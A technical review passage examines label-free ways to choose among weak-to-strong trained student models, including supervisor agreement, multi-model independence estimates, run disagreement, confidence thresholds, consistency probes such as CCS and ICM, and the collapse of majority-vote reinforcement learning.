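One response is to stop short of maximum agreement. If Students A and B are checkpoints of one run and B comes first, this works well, because most of the agreement gained after B consists of repeated errors. But Student C, which matches 80% of the supervisor's correct answers and repeats 58% of its errors, has the same 73.4% agreement as B, and its accuracy is 68.6%, lower than the supervisor's. Agreement can't distinguish B, which has learned the task and little else, from C, which has learned neither the task nor the supervisor very well. How far short to stop also depends on what the student would learn next, which is unknown here, as it was in the two-direction model, where it made the best stopping time ambiguous.

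Scoring only the questions on which the supervisor is confident makes agreement a better measure of accuracy on those questions. If the supervisor is right on 95% of them, the correction (1 − a)(1 − 2q) can't exceed 5 points in either direction. But the questions it removes are the ones where the candidates differ most in accuracy. Suppose the supervisor is confident on 40% of questions and right on 95% of those, and right on about 53% of the rest, which gives the same 70% overall. Only 2 of every 30 errors are then among the confident questions. If Students A and B have the same p and q on both groups, the scores on the confident questions are:

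| | Agreement | Accuracy | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 93.3% | 92.3% | 78.5% |
| Student B | 88.9% | 90.9% | 85.4% |

Student A really is better on the confident questions, and the rule correctly detects this, but B is far better overall.

The repair also depends on the supervisor's confidence being reliable. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, so answers given with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. Even so, training only on the most confident 5–20% of labels in each class helped only when the labels were very bad, around 60% accurate, and stopped helping at about 70–80% accuracy. Uzunoğlu and colleagues warn that confidently wrong labels can do severe damage when the data differ from what the supervisor was trained on. Their filter doesn't rely on stated confidence, but it must be trained on true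 labels.

A third repair is to look for a student whose agreement equals the supervisor's estimated accuracy, as a perfect student's would. This favours B, at 73.4%, over A, at 84.5%, when the supervisor is right 70% of the time. Setting agreement equal to a in the identity gives

accuracy = 1 − 2(1 − a) · q

For this supervisor, a student that matches the target exactly could have any accuracy from 40% to 100%, depending on how many of the supervisor's errors it repeats. Student C also scores as well as B on this test. The choice of student also depends on the estimate of a. If the user believes the supervisor is right 80% of the time, A is closer to the target than B, and the rule again picks the worse student. The supervisor's average confidence can estimate a if it is well calibrated, but checking the calibration requires true labels. EleutherAI, which had used weak-label validation,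 concluded that verifying whether a student has generalized well requires a ground-truth signal more reliable than naive human supervision.

A good estimate of the supervisor's accuracy, a, is more useful for rejecting candidates than for choosing one. On questions with two answers, a student's accuracy cannot exceed 1 − |agreement − a|. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, a student that agrees with it on 98% of questions can be at most 72% accurate, so a user could discard that student as a near-copy without any true labels. The limit for Student A is 85.5%, just above B's actual accuracy, so it would not rule A out.

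## Can agreement among several models reveal how accurate the student is?

The agreement rate between a student and its supervisor includes copied errors as well as correct answers. Adding a third model gives two more agreement rates, and under strong assumptions the three rates determine all three models' accuracies without true labels.

### Three models with independent errors

Take a yes-or-no task in which half of the true answers are "yes", and code "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1. The product of two models' answers is +1 when they agree and −1 when they don't, so its mean for models i and j is

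Mij = 2 × agreement − 1

Accuracy can be put on the same scale:

b = 2 × accuracy − 1

This is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. It is also the mean of the model's answer multiplied by the true answer, because that product is +1 when the model is right and −1 when it is wrong. Now suppose that, given the true answer, one model's mistakes are unrelated to the other's, and that each model is equally accurate on "yes" and "no" questions. Then

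Mij = bi · bj

Three models give three of these equations and three unknowns. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third leaves b1 squared, so

b1 = √(M12 · M13 / M23)

If a model favours one answer, the equations still work on a balanced task once the user subtracts the product of the two models' mean answers from Mij.

Let model 1 be the supervisor, model 2 the student and model 3 some other model. Suppose they agree on 74% of questions (1 and 2), 71% (1 and 3) and 78% (2 and 3), so that M12 = 0.48, M13 = 0.42 and M23 = 0.56. Then

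b1 = √(0.48 × 0.42 / 0.56) = 0.6

b2 = 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8

b3 = 0.42 / 0.6 = 0.7

The accuracies are 80%, 90% and 85%. The agreement rates would be the same if every b had the opposite sign, so the user also has to assume that the models do better than chance.

The idea goes back at least to Dawid and Skene (1979), whom Li and Cai cite for inferring the reliability of several labellers from their agreement, assuming conditional independence. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) mentions two later approaches. Jaffe and colleagues relate accuracy to the covariances between classifiers' answers, assuming independent errors and better-than-chance performance. Platanios and colleagues use logical constraints that follow from assumptions about the classifiers.

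### When the student copies its supervisor

A weak-to-strong student learns from its supervisor's answers, so independence is the wrong assumption to make about this pair. In the example, independence means that the student repeats 10% of the supervisor's errors, the same as its overall error rate. Suppose it repeats 25% of them instead, but makes fewer other mistakes and stays 90% accurate. The two models now agree on 80% of questions, so M12 rises to 0.60. If the other two rates stay the same, the student's estimate becomes

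b2 = √(0.60 × 0.56 / 0.42) = 0.894

That is an accuracy of about 95%. The supervisor's estimate rises to 84%, and the third model's falls from 85% to 81%, although no model's actual accuracy has changed.

The inflation also affects the choice between students. With the supervisor and third model fixed, M13 is the same for every student, so ranking students by estimated accuracy means ranking them by M12 · M23. Half of that score is still agreement with the supervisor. Students A and B from the previous section, whose supervisor was 70% accurate, show the effect. Suppose the third model is 85% accurate and its errors are independent of everyone else's:

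| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 78.5% | 85.4% |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 84.5% | 73.4% |
| Agreement with the third model | 70.0% | 74.8% |
| Accuracy estimated from all three models | 99.6% | 95.5% |

Student A, the worse student, has the higher three-model estimate, but student B agrees more often with the third model. If a user really had a model whose errors were independent of the students' errors, they could rank the students by agreement with it, without using the supervisor.

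Such a model may be hard to find, because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose three models are always right on the easy half of a test and right 60% of the time on the hard half, with independent errors within each half. Each is 80% accurate, but the formula gives 86%. The estimate is too high because all three models make their mistakes on the same half of the test, even though none of them copied another.

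A fourth model makes it possible to check the assumption without true labels. If all four models have independent errors, then

M12 · M34 = M13 · M24 = M14 · M23

Copying between models 1 and 2 raises only the first product, so the user can see that something is wrong. The user can't tell which pair is responsible, because copying between models 3 and 4 would look the same.

But the check can't detect a source of error that all the models share. Suppose four students learn from one supervisor, and each disagrees with the supervisor's labels on a random 10% of questions. Every pair then has M = 0.64, so the three products match and the formula gives each student an accuracy of 90%. That 90% is how often each student agrees with the supervisor. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, each student is right 66% of the time.

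### Disagreement between two runs

A simpler method needs only two training runs of the same model. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers on the same labelled data with different random seeds. The share of new, unlabelled images on which the two runs disagreed was close to each run's error rate, although in principle two classifiers that each have an error rate of 10% could disagree on anything from 0% to 20% of images.

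This estimate relies on a different assumption from the three-model formula, so the two can give different results. If two equally accurate runs disagree on 10% of yes-or-no questions, the independence formula gives an estimated accuracy of about 95% for each run, while this method gives 90%.

The assumption behind it is calibration. Imagine training very many runs, and take all the questions on which a share q of the runs answers "yes". The collection of runs is calibrated if the true answer is also "yes" for a share q of those questions. Two randomly chosen runs disagree on them at the rate

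q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

The true answer is "yes" for a share q of the questions in the group, and a randomly chosen run wrongly answers "no" to a share 1 − q of these. It also wrongly answers "yes" to a share q of the remaining questions, whose true answer is "no". Its error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), the same as the disagreement rate. Since this holds for every q, average disagreement equals average error.

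Jiang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 training images and 100 networks for each comparison:

| What differed between the runs | Average test error | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

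Disagreement also ranked hyperparameter settings fairly well. Its rank correlation with test error (Kendall's tau) was generally above 0.85. But when the comparison included only networks trained with data augmentation, or only those trained without it, tau fell to around 0.6, which means that disagreement put about 80% of pairs in the right order. For a user choosing among broadly similar candidates, tau is likely to be closer to 0.6.

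Kirsch and Gal (2022) point out in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that checking the calibration assumption on new data requires true labels, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as disagreement increased, both on ordinary test images and on images from a different source. Test error still rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, but the calibration measures did not explain this pattern. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that checking calibration requires labels, but suggest that it may be safe to assume calibration when the test data resemble the training data.

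### Two runs with one supervisor

In weak-to-strong training, the students learn from weak labels, so even a well-behaved collection of runs would be calibrated to the supervisor's labels rather than the true ones. Disagreement between two runs would then estimate how often a student departs from the supervisor's labels.

For example, take a group of questions to which 90% of the runs answer "yes", and suppose the supervisor also answers "yes" to 90% of them. Two runs disagree on 18% of these questions, and a run departs from the weak labels equally often. If the true answer is "yes" for only 60% of the group, a run's actual error rate is

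0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42%

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, show how closely a network can reproduce errors in its labels. They labelled CIFAR-10 images as animals or objects, but changed the label of a random 30% of the cats to "object". Although none of the labels was "cat", a network that fitted all its training labels then classified about 30% of new cats as objects and classified the other animals almost normally.

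How closely disagreement between two runs matches their error rate depends on which cats the supervisor mislabelled. If it mislabelled cats at random, two runs that each got 30% of new cats wrong, independently of each other, would disagree on 42% of them, which overstates the error rate. If it instead mislabelled every black cat, and 30% of cats were black, both runs could learn that rule perfectly. They would then agree on every cat while getting 30% of them wrong.

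Low disagreement between two training runs is a poor reason to choose a student, because both runs may have learned the supervisor's errors rather than the task. When the supervisor is a model, a user can also measure the student's agreement with the weak labels directly, without a second training run.

Training the two runs on labels from different supervisors would help reveal errors that only one supervisor makes, but errors that both make would stay hidden. Li and Cai show why for numerical answers. Adding some quantity to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the weak labels unchanged, so comparing supervisors can reveal only how their errors differ.

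### Agreement on familiar and unfamiliar data

Baek and colleagues use agreement to estimate how much accuracy changes when the data change. Their method needs true labels for the familiar data but only unlabelled examples of the new data. It relies on a pattern seen on many benchmarks, where plotting models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on new data gives nearly a straight line. When it does, plotting how often pairs of neural networks agree on each kind of data gives almost the same line.

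The simplest version of the method has three steps:

1. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the familiar data and on the new data.
2. Convert these rates to the probit scale, which replaces a percentage with the matching point on a standard normal curve, and fit a line with slope a and intercept b.
3. Measure each model's accuracy on the familiar data and use the line to predict its accuracy on the new data.

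In symbols, with Φ⁻¹ for the probit conversion,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

For instance, if the line has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.2 on the probit scale, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data should have about 79.5% accuracy on the new data.

A more elaborate version also uses each model's own agreement rates on the new data. Baek and colleagues compared its predictions with those from plain agreement, which treats the agreement rate itself as the accuracy. The average errors, in percentage points, included:

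| New data | Agreement line | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (a reproduction of CIFAR-10) | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| ImageNetV2 (a reproduction of ImageNet) | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Camelyon17 (cancer tissue) | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 5.0 | 7.4 |

On the last two datasets, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line. A user could see the scatter in the agreement rates without true labels and know to distrust the prediction, which is an advantage over plain agreement.

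The method also worked on checkpoints of a single run, with average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. But a rising line keeps models in the same order as on familiar data, so selection only requires picking the model that is most accurate on that data. The agreement rates help the user decide whether this is safe.

Finetuned language models need more care. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests models that start from the same pretrained weights and receive only light further training. Such runs can agree too much on new data, because they stay close to their common starting point. Only a different random final layer for each run reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. The prediction errors below are percentages of the true score:

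| What differed between the runs | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | SNLI (whether one sentence implies another) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random final layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the training data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of the training data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

The image results come from a classifier trained on frozen features, and the other results come from fully finetuned language models. Burns and colleagues' language students all started with the same final layer, so students from different checkpoints and seeds would probably agree too much for this method to work. Initializing the final layer randomly might fix that. Combining different pretrained models might also help, since the 2024 paper found that their agreement rates also followed the accuracy line on language tasks.

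Neither remedy removes errors that the students learned from a shared supervisor. Suppose people can label easy questions correctly, and the user wants to estimate several students' accuracy on hard ones. If all the students trained on one supervisor's answers to the hard questions, they may agree because they copied the same mistakes, which would push the agreement line above the accuracy line. The agreement rates could still lie on a straight line, so the built-in check might miss the problem. Using weak labels for the familiar data would be worse, because the method would then start from the students' agreement with the supervisor and predict that agreement on the hard questions, rather than accuracy.

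A user could avoid the problem by training only on the easy questions with true labels. This is closer to the conditions under which Baek and colleagues tested the method, but it gives up the weak supervision on hard questions.

### Choosing the student that fits the weak labels less well

The methods above treat agreement as evidence of accuracy, but the previous section described a case in which a larger misfit, or squared distance from the weak labels, means a better linear student. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also proves a more general inequality:

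student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

As in the linear case, the student must be able to represent the truth and must fit the weak labels as closely as it can. Here that fit is measured over all the data, not only the training examples. The student need not be linear, but any weighted average of two possible students must also be a possible student.

In the proof, the supervisor, the student and the truth form a triangle whose sides are root mean squared differences. The student is the point closest to the supervisor in a set that also contains the truth. Because the set contains every weighted average of its members, the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is therefore at least the student's error (its squared distance from the truth) plus the misfit (its squared distance from the supervisor).

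The paper then used the inequality to choose among students. It took one strong model of molecules, trained a separate copy on labels from each of eight weaker models, and picked the copy with the smallest value of supervisor's error minus misfit. The results for three chemical properties, averaged over three splits of the data, were:

| Dataset | True error of the student picked | Lowest true error among the eight |
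|---|---|---|
| Lipop (lipophilicity) | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL (solubility in water) | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv (energy of dissolving in water) | 5.00 | 3.84 |

The rule found the best student on two of the three datasets, but the experiments did not exactly meet the inequality's conditions. On Lipop, all eight students' errors exceeded the supposed upper limit, and on the other two datasets some of the limits were negative, which is impossible for a squared error. So the score was useful for ranking these students but did not bound their errors.

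It also needs the supervisor's true error, which can't be measured without true labels. With a single supervisor, that error is the same for every candidate, so the user could ignore it and pick the candidate with the largest misfit. A user doing weak-label validation with squared error would compare the same misfits but pick the smallest.

Choosing the checkpoint with the largest misfit can work badly. In the two-direction model from the section on stopping, misfit is largest before training starts, so this rule would select the untrained student, whose error is higher than the supervisor's.

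Misfit can also approximate how much worse the student is than its supervisor. This happened when the researchers swapped the roles, so that an eight-layer network supervised a two-layer one. It also happened with the original roles when the networks had little pretraining data, because the smaller network had then learned better features. A user who assumes the larger model is better could therefore mistake a decline for an improvement.

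Li and Cai constructed a precise example of this ambiguity, in which two worlds have the same supervisor labels, the same student and a misfit of 1. The student's error is 3 lower than the supervisor's in one world and 1 higher in the other. The inequality doesn't apply because the student can't represent part of the truth, and the unlabelled data can't be used to determine how that part relates to the supervisor's answers.

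### Predicting the result from the models' features

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compares the models' internal features instead of their answers. Suppose the correct answer depends partly on sarcasm, which the student's features capture but the supervisor's don't. A student trained on true labels would learn to take sarcasm into account, but it can't learn this from the supervisor's labels. The paper's metric measures how much the student's main features capture that the supervisor's main features miss. A lower value predicts that the student will end up closer to the strong ceiling.

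The theory concerns the mean squared difference between the predictions of the weakly trained student and those of the strong ceiling. Under suitable conditions, including weak regularization,

student's error ≈ this difference + strong ceiling's error

In the theory, the size of the difference depends on how much of the true answer lies in the overlap. Measuring that requires true labels, so the metric uses the size of the overlap instead. The paper reports a strong correlation between the metric and weak-to-strong performance in experiments on eight datasets, with 150 small transformers and 52 large language models. One of those experiments used true labels to tune the metric's settings.

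This makes the metric better suited to choosing a supervisor for a given student than to choosing between students. With the student fixed, the ceiling's error is the same for every supervisor, so ranking supervisors by the difference is enough. Two students can have different ceilings, and a poor student might score well because its features cover little that the supervisor's features miss. The metric is also little help in choosing random seeds or stopping points, because the theory treats the student's features as fixed and its final layer as fully trained.

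## Can the student's own confidence and consistency reveal its accuracy?

A user with only one student can still look for signs of accuracy in its outputs. The student gives a probability with each answer, which shows how confident it is. The user can also ask the same question in several forms and see whether the answers contradict one another.

### Turning confidence into an accuracy estimate

A well-calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, but models are rarely well calibrated on unfamiliar data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) compares average confidence with methods that correct it using labelled examples from familiar data. One of these, difference of confidences, estimates accuracy on new data by taking the model's accuracy on familiar data and adding the change in average confidence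 from familiar to new data.

Their own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has three steps:

1. Score each labelled example by the model's confidence in its answer.
2. Find the threshold t at which the share of examples scoring below t equals the model's error rate on those examples.
3. Estimate the model's accuracy on new data as the share of unlabelled examples that score above t.

Suppose a model answers ten questions from each dataset with these invented confidences:

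| Data | Confidence in each answer | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, labelled | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.84, 0.78, 0.70, 0.62, 0.55 | 0.82 |
| New, unlabelled | 0.98, 0.94, 0.90, 0.81, 0.74, 0.68, 0.64, 0.60, 0.57, 0.54 | 0.74 |

If the model gets eight of the ten familiar questions right, its error rate is 20%, so ATC can set the threshold at 0.65 because two of the ten answers score below it. On the new data, six of the ten answers score above 0.65, so ATC estimates 60% accuracy. Average confidence gives 74%, and difference of confidences gives 80 + (74 − 82) = 72%.

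Garg and colleagues tested the methods on images and text. For the results below, they first used labelled familiar data to adjust each model's overall level of confidence. ATC here uses negative entropy as its score, which is highest when the model puts all its probability on one answer. The third column uses the disagreement between two training runs, the method of Jiang and colleagues. The figures are average errors in percentage points:

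| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement of two runs | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of CIFAR-10 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Natural changes to ImageNet | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| LIVING-17, with subgroups absent from training | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC was the most accurate in all four cases, but it was still off by more than 11 points when the new data contained unfamiliar subgroups. A student moving from questions people can judge to questions they can't may face a similar change.

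Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of change in the data. Without assumptions about the model, labelled familiar data and unlabelled new data determine its accuracy on the new data only if they also determine the correct labels for that data. ATC assumes that the same threshold will work on both datasets.

In weak-to-strong training, the labelled examples for average thresholded confidence (ATC) could be easy questions with true answers. If the user takes held-out weak labels instead, ATC fits its threshold to the student's rate of disagreement with its supervisor. On more questions from the same task, ATC would then return the agreement rate, which weak-label validation already measures.

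### What training does to confidence

Training on weak labels that are probabilities changes what the student's confidence means, because cross-entropy pushes the student's probability towards the average weak label over all the questions the student can't tell apart.

Take a balanced yes-or-no task on which the supervisor is 70% accurate and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.7. The supervisor is perfectly calibrated. Now compare two students that fit its labels as well as they can:

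- The first can tell which answer is true, but not where the supervisor goes wrong. Among questions whose true answer is "yes", the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on 70% and 0.3 on the other 30%. The average is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. This student is right every time with a confidence of only 58%.
- The second has learned to predict the supervisor's answers, including its errors. Its confidence is 70%, and so is its accuracy.

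Average confidence would favour the copy over the perfect student. Even a calibrated supervisor doesn't guarantee calibrated students.

The confidence loss distorts the score in another way. With a weight of 0.75 on the student's own answer, the target gives that answer a probability of at least 0.75, whatever the weak label. A student that fits these targets will be at least 75% confident in every answer, right or wrong, so its high confidence isn't evidence of accuracy. Comparing its score with that of a student trained without this loss would be especially misleading.

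ATC could correct for a general rise or fall in confidence because it sets a separate threshold for each student, but it would still need true labels to set those thresholds.

### What contradictions can reveal

Consistency checks compare answers that should be logically related. Three common ones are:

- A paraphrase should get the same answer as the original question.
- A statement and its negation should get opposite answers.
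- When two responses swap places, the student should still prefer the same one.

The AI agents of Wen and colleagues found a training objective based on the third check.

For yes-or-no judgements, contradictions put a firm limit on accuracy. If a student contradicts itself on a pair, exactly one of its two answers is right. Let c be the share of pairs on which it is consistent, and r its accuracy on those pairs. Its accuracy over both versions is then

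accuracy = c · r + (1 − c)/2

Since r can range from 0 to 1, accuracy must lie between (1 − c)/2 and (1 + c)/2. A student that is consistent on 60% of pairs can be at most 80% accurate. A student that always prefers whichever response comes first is never consistent under swapping, and is right exactly half the time.

The limit is much less useful for good candidates. A student that is consistent on 98% of pairs could have any accuracy from 1% to 99%. If it has learned from its supervisor to read sarcastic praise as real praise, it may make the same mistake on every paraphrase. A student that always prefers the longer response will also pass the swap test perfectly.

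### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) turns the negation check into a way of finding truth inside a model. Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). For each question, they make one version that ends in "yes" and another that ends in "no". They then record the model's activations and subtract the average activation of each group, so that a probe can't simply detect which word comes last. The probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average of

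(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second term, the probe could answer 0.5 to everything and still get a loss of zero. With both terms, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two values of 0.5 give 0.25, and 1 and 0 give zero. Reversing them to 0 and 1 also gives zero, so the loss can't be used to tell which of the two opposite answers means "true".

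There is a deeper problem. In Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, the researchers prove that arbitrary features, and not just knowledge, satisfy the structure that CCS looks for. To see why, take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and set

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

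Both terms are then zero on every question, so the probe is perfectly consistent and confident even though it detects animals rather than correct answers. In practice, a linear probe can only find a property that the model's activations represent linearly. This rules out many properties, but not necessarily the supervisor's answer or a common human misconception.

Farquhar and colleagues showed experimentally that this happens in real models. In several settings, unsupervised methods found a prominent feature other than knowledge, such as whether a statement agreed with the opinion of a character in the prompt. Selecting the student with the lowest CCS loss would have the same weakness, because a student that had learned the supervisor's answers perfectly could also have zero loss.

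### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) labels a whole dataset by searching for labels that don't contradict one another and that a pretrained model can predict from one another. To test a label, it shows the model other labelled examples and measures the probability the model assigns to that label.

Anthropic reports that training on ICM's labels matched or exceeded training on human supervision across various tasks, including training general-purpose chat assistants. But *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) also includes a task designed to make the method fail. The researchers generated pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and always labelled that one as better. They asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's judgments of poem quality have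 nothing to do with the sun.

ICM's search may matter less than the model's existing knowledge. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared ICM with simpler methods that share some of its components. In one, the model labels examples, adds them with their labels to its next prompt, and repeats. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method produced labels of similar accuracy with much less compute.

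A user could rank students by their agreement with ICM's labels, which would then serve as the third model from the previous section. But if the same pretrained model produced both the labels and the students, their errors are unlikely to be independent. Scoring each student by how well its own answers predict one another would be riskier. If a supervisor always mistakes sarcasm for praise, its labels are easy to predict from examples, and so are the answers of a student that copies it.

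### Testing these methods where truth is less prominent

Canavan and colleagues suspected that standard benchmarks made unsupervised methods look too reliable, because truth was often the most prominent feature of the data. They tested prompting methods and probes on Llama 3.1 models. The methods could use unlabelled examples of a hard task, labelled examples of a much easier one, or both.

In one experiment, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. The researchers added an irrelevant feature to one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt indicated that a character agreed with that solution. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the feature was extra punctuation, and within 2 points when it was a change of tense.

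The prompt often failed to direct the methods to the right feature. With a prompt about whether political statements were factually correct, every method except ensembles of one type of probe produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. A user who checked those labels for internal consistency might have found nothing wrong.

Unbalanced training data also caused problems. Canavan and colleagues trained methods to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones, using training sets that were 99% or 100% safe. No method trained on these sets exceeded an AUC of 0.75. A probe trained on an unrelated easy task with true labels reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 on the 8-billion one. Imbalance wasn't always harmful, however. On mathematics, some unsupervised probes worked as well or better when every training solution was wrong.

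Another experiment mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements that have no objectively correct answer. Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones with an AUC above 0.8, but none gave much higher confidence on mathematics than on the value judgements. Combining several probes, or adding supervision from the easy task, helped only partly.

These results may slightly overstate how well the unsupervised probes work. The researchers chose the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified mathematics problems, and used test labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's output meant "true". A real user without labels could do neither. The study did not cover weak-to-strong finetuning, so we can't directly infer from its figures how well these scores would rank students.

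### When agreement becomes the reward

Reinforcement learning that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority vote shows what happens when training directly optimises a consistency score.

*Co-RL* (2026) analyses this reward for problems with one correct and one incorrect answer. Training raises the model's probability of being correct when that probability is above one half and lowers it when it is below. In both cases, the model's answers agree with each other more often.

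Suppose p is 0.6 on three quarters of the problems and 0.4 on the rest. If training affects each problem separately, accuracy rises from 55% to 75%. If the proportions are reversed, it falls from 45% to 25%. The reward curve is the same in both cases, because a 60–40 split produces the same amount of agreement whichever answer is right. The user would see agreement approach 100% but couldn't tell whether accuracy had risen or fallen by 20 points.

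In real models, training on one problem also affects the others. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on its own majority votes. With DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems, accuracy on separate tests rose for about 400–600 steps, nearly as fast as when training on true answers, and then collapsed. The reward jumped at the same time because the model had started to give almost the same final answer to every problem, which guarantees perfect agreement among its votes.

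He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tried five label-free rewards on a smaller model. All five eventually failed, in different ways:

| Reward | What happened with continued training |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Self-certainty (distance from a uniform guess at each word) | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Probability of the whole response | Responses became too short |
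| Low entropy, measured in two ways | Responses became repetitive |

Changing the settings mostly changed when the decline began, and even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The size of the training set mattered more. Models trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while those trained on 512 or more did not. Ding attributes this to parameters that problems share. Removing the shared direction in a small model prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

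The reward can still be unreliable when the training set is small. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapted a 1.5-billion-parameter model to AIME25, a set of competition problems. The most common answer's share of the votes approached 100% while accuracy fell to zero.

Agreement can rise because a model is learning or because it is collapsing. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that label-free methods recovered most of the gain from training on true answers. It also reports that training a 4-billion-parameter model on true answers raised its majority-vote score almost as much as training it on that score.

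Weak-to-strong students usually train on fixed labels, which protects them from this cycle. Shafayat and colleagues collected majority votes from the original model once, never updated them, and got stable training with similar accuracy. The cycle is a greater concern when the student's changing answers become part of its target, as in the confidence loss.

### Can a user stop before the collapse?

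Shafayat and colleagues showed that early stopping can work, but they used true labels. They held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped when accuracy on that set was highest. Accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its peak when they stopped. They also delayed the collapse without labels by training only on the third of the problems with the largest majorities.

One label-free warning in their experiment was a sharp rise in KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. But the rise coincided with the fall in accuracy, so a user waiting for it would stop after the decline had begun. Setting a threshold in advance would also be hard, because in the experiments of He and colleagues, KL divergence reached 0.057 in a stable run on 32 problems and only about twice that in a run that collapsed.

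Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, looked for an earlier sign by measuring the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changed from one step to the next. The flip rate typically rose early and then collapsed before accuracy visibly fell. For one small Llama model, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high, but in only 3.3% after it dropped.

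Yuan and colleagues interpret this signal in the opposite way. Their stopping rule treats settled predictions as a sign that the model has learned the general structure. Predictions also settle when a model becomes sure of correct answers. Lin and colleagues therefore tracked whether each problem had ever had competing answers, and used this to reduce or skip risky updates instead of stopping the run. Across four mathematics benchmarks, this raised the Llama model's average accuracy from 24.1% under ordinary majority-vote training to 29.2%. Two Qwen models gained 3.2 and 2.1 points. These gains suggest the flip rate contains useful information, but they don't show that it can pick the best checkpoint.

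He et al. propose the "model collapse step" for choosing which model to train. A model that collapses later under majority-vote training should gain more from later training on true answers, and this held fairly well across seven models. As defined, the measure requires true answers, although they describe it as label-free. It is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, and reward accuracy compares the model's rewards with those based on true answers. A user without labels would need a substitute for reward accuracy.

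Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, tested label-free monitoring directly by training image models without labels on synthetic images whose underlying properties he knew. In nine of ten standard runs, a simple readout suddenly became worse at recovering those properties while the training loss kept improving. Of 11 label-free signals, eight rated the declining runs above stable ones at every checkpoint after the decline began. Even the best alarm, chosen with hindsight, detected only 9 of 26 declines within ten passes of their start. Picking the checkpoint with the lowest loss was no better than keeping the last one. The models were small and their training objective differed from that of weak-to-strong training, but the results show that a signal can improve steadily while a model suddenly gets worse.

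### Rejecting candidates and ranking them

Consistency is most useful for rejecting candidates. On yes-or-no tasks, a low consistency score limits how accurate a student can be, whatever errors it makes. A user can also reject a student that writes repetitive text, produces responses too short to solve the problem, or gives the same answer to nearly every question. For this last check, the user needs a rough idea of how varied the correct answers should be, since a student that calls 99% of commands safe may be right.

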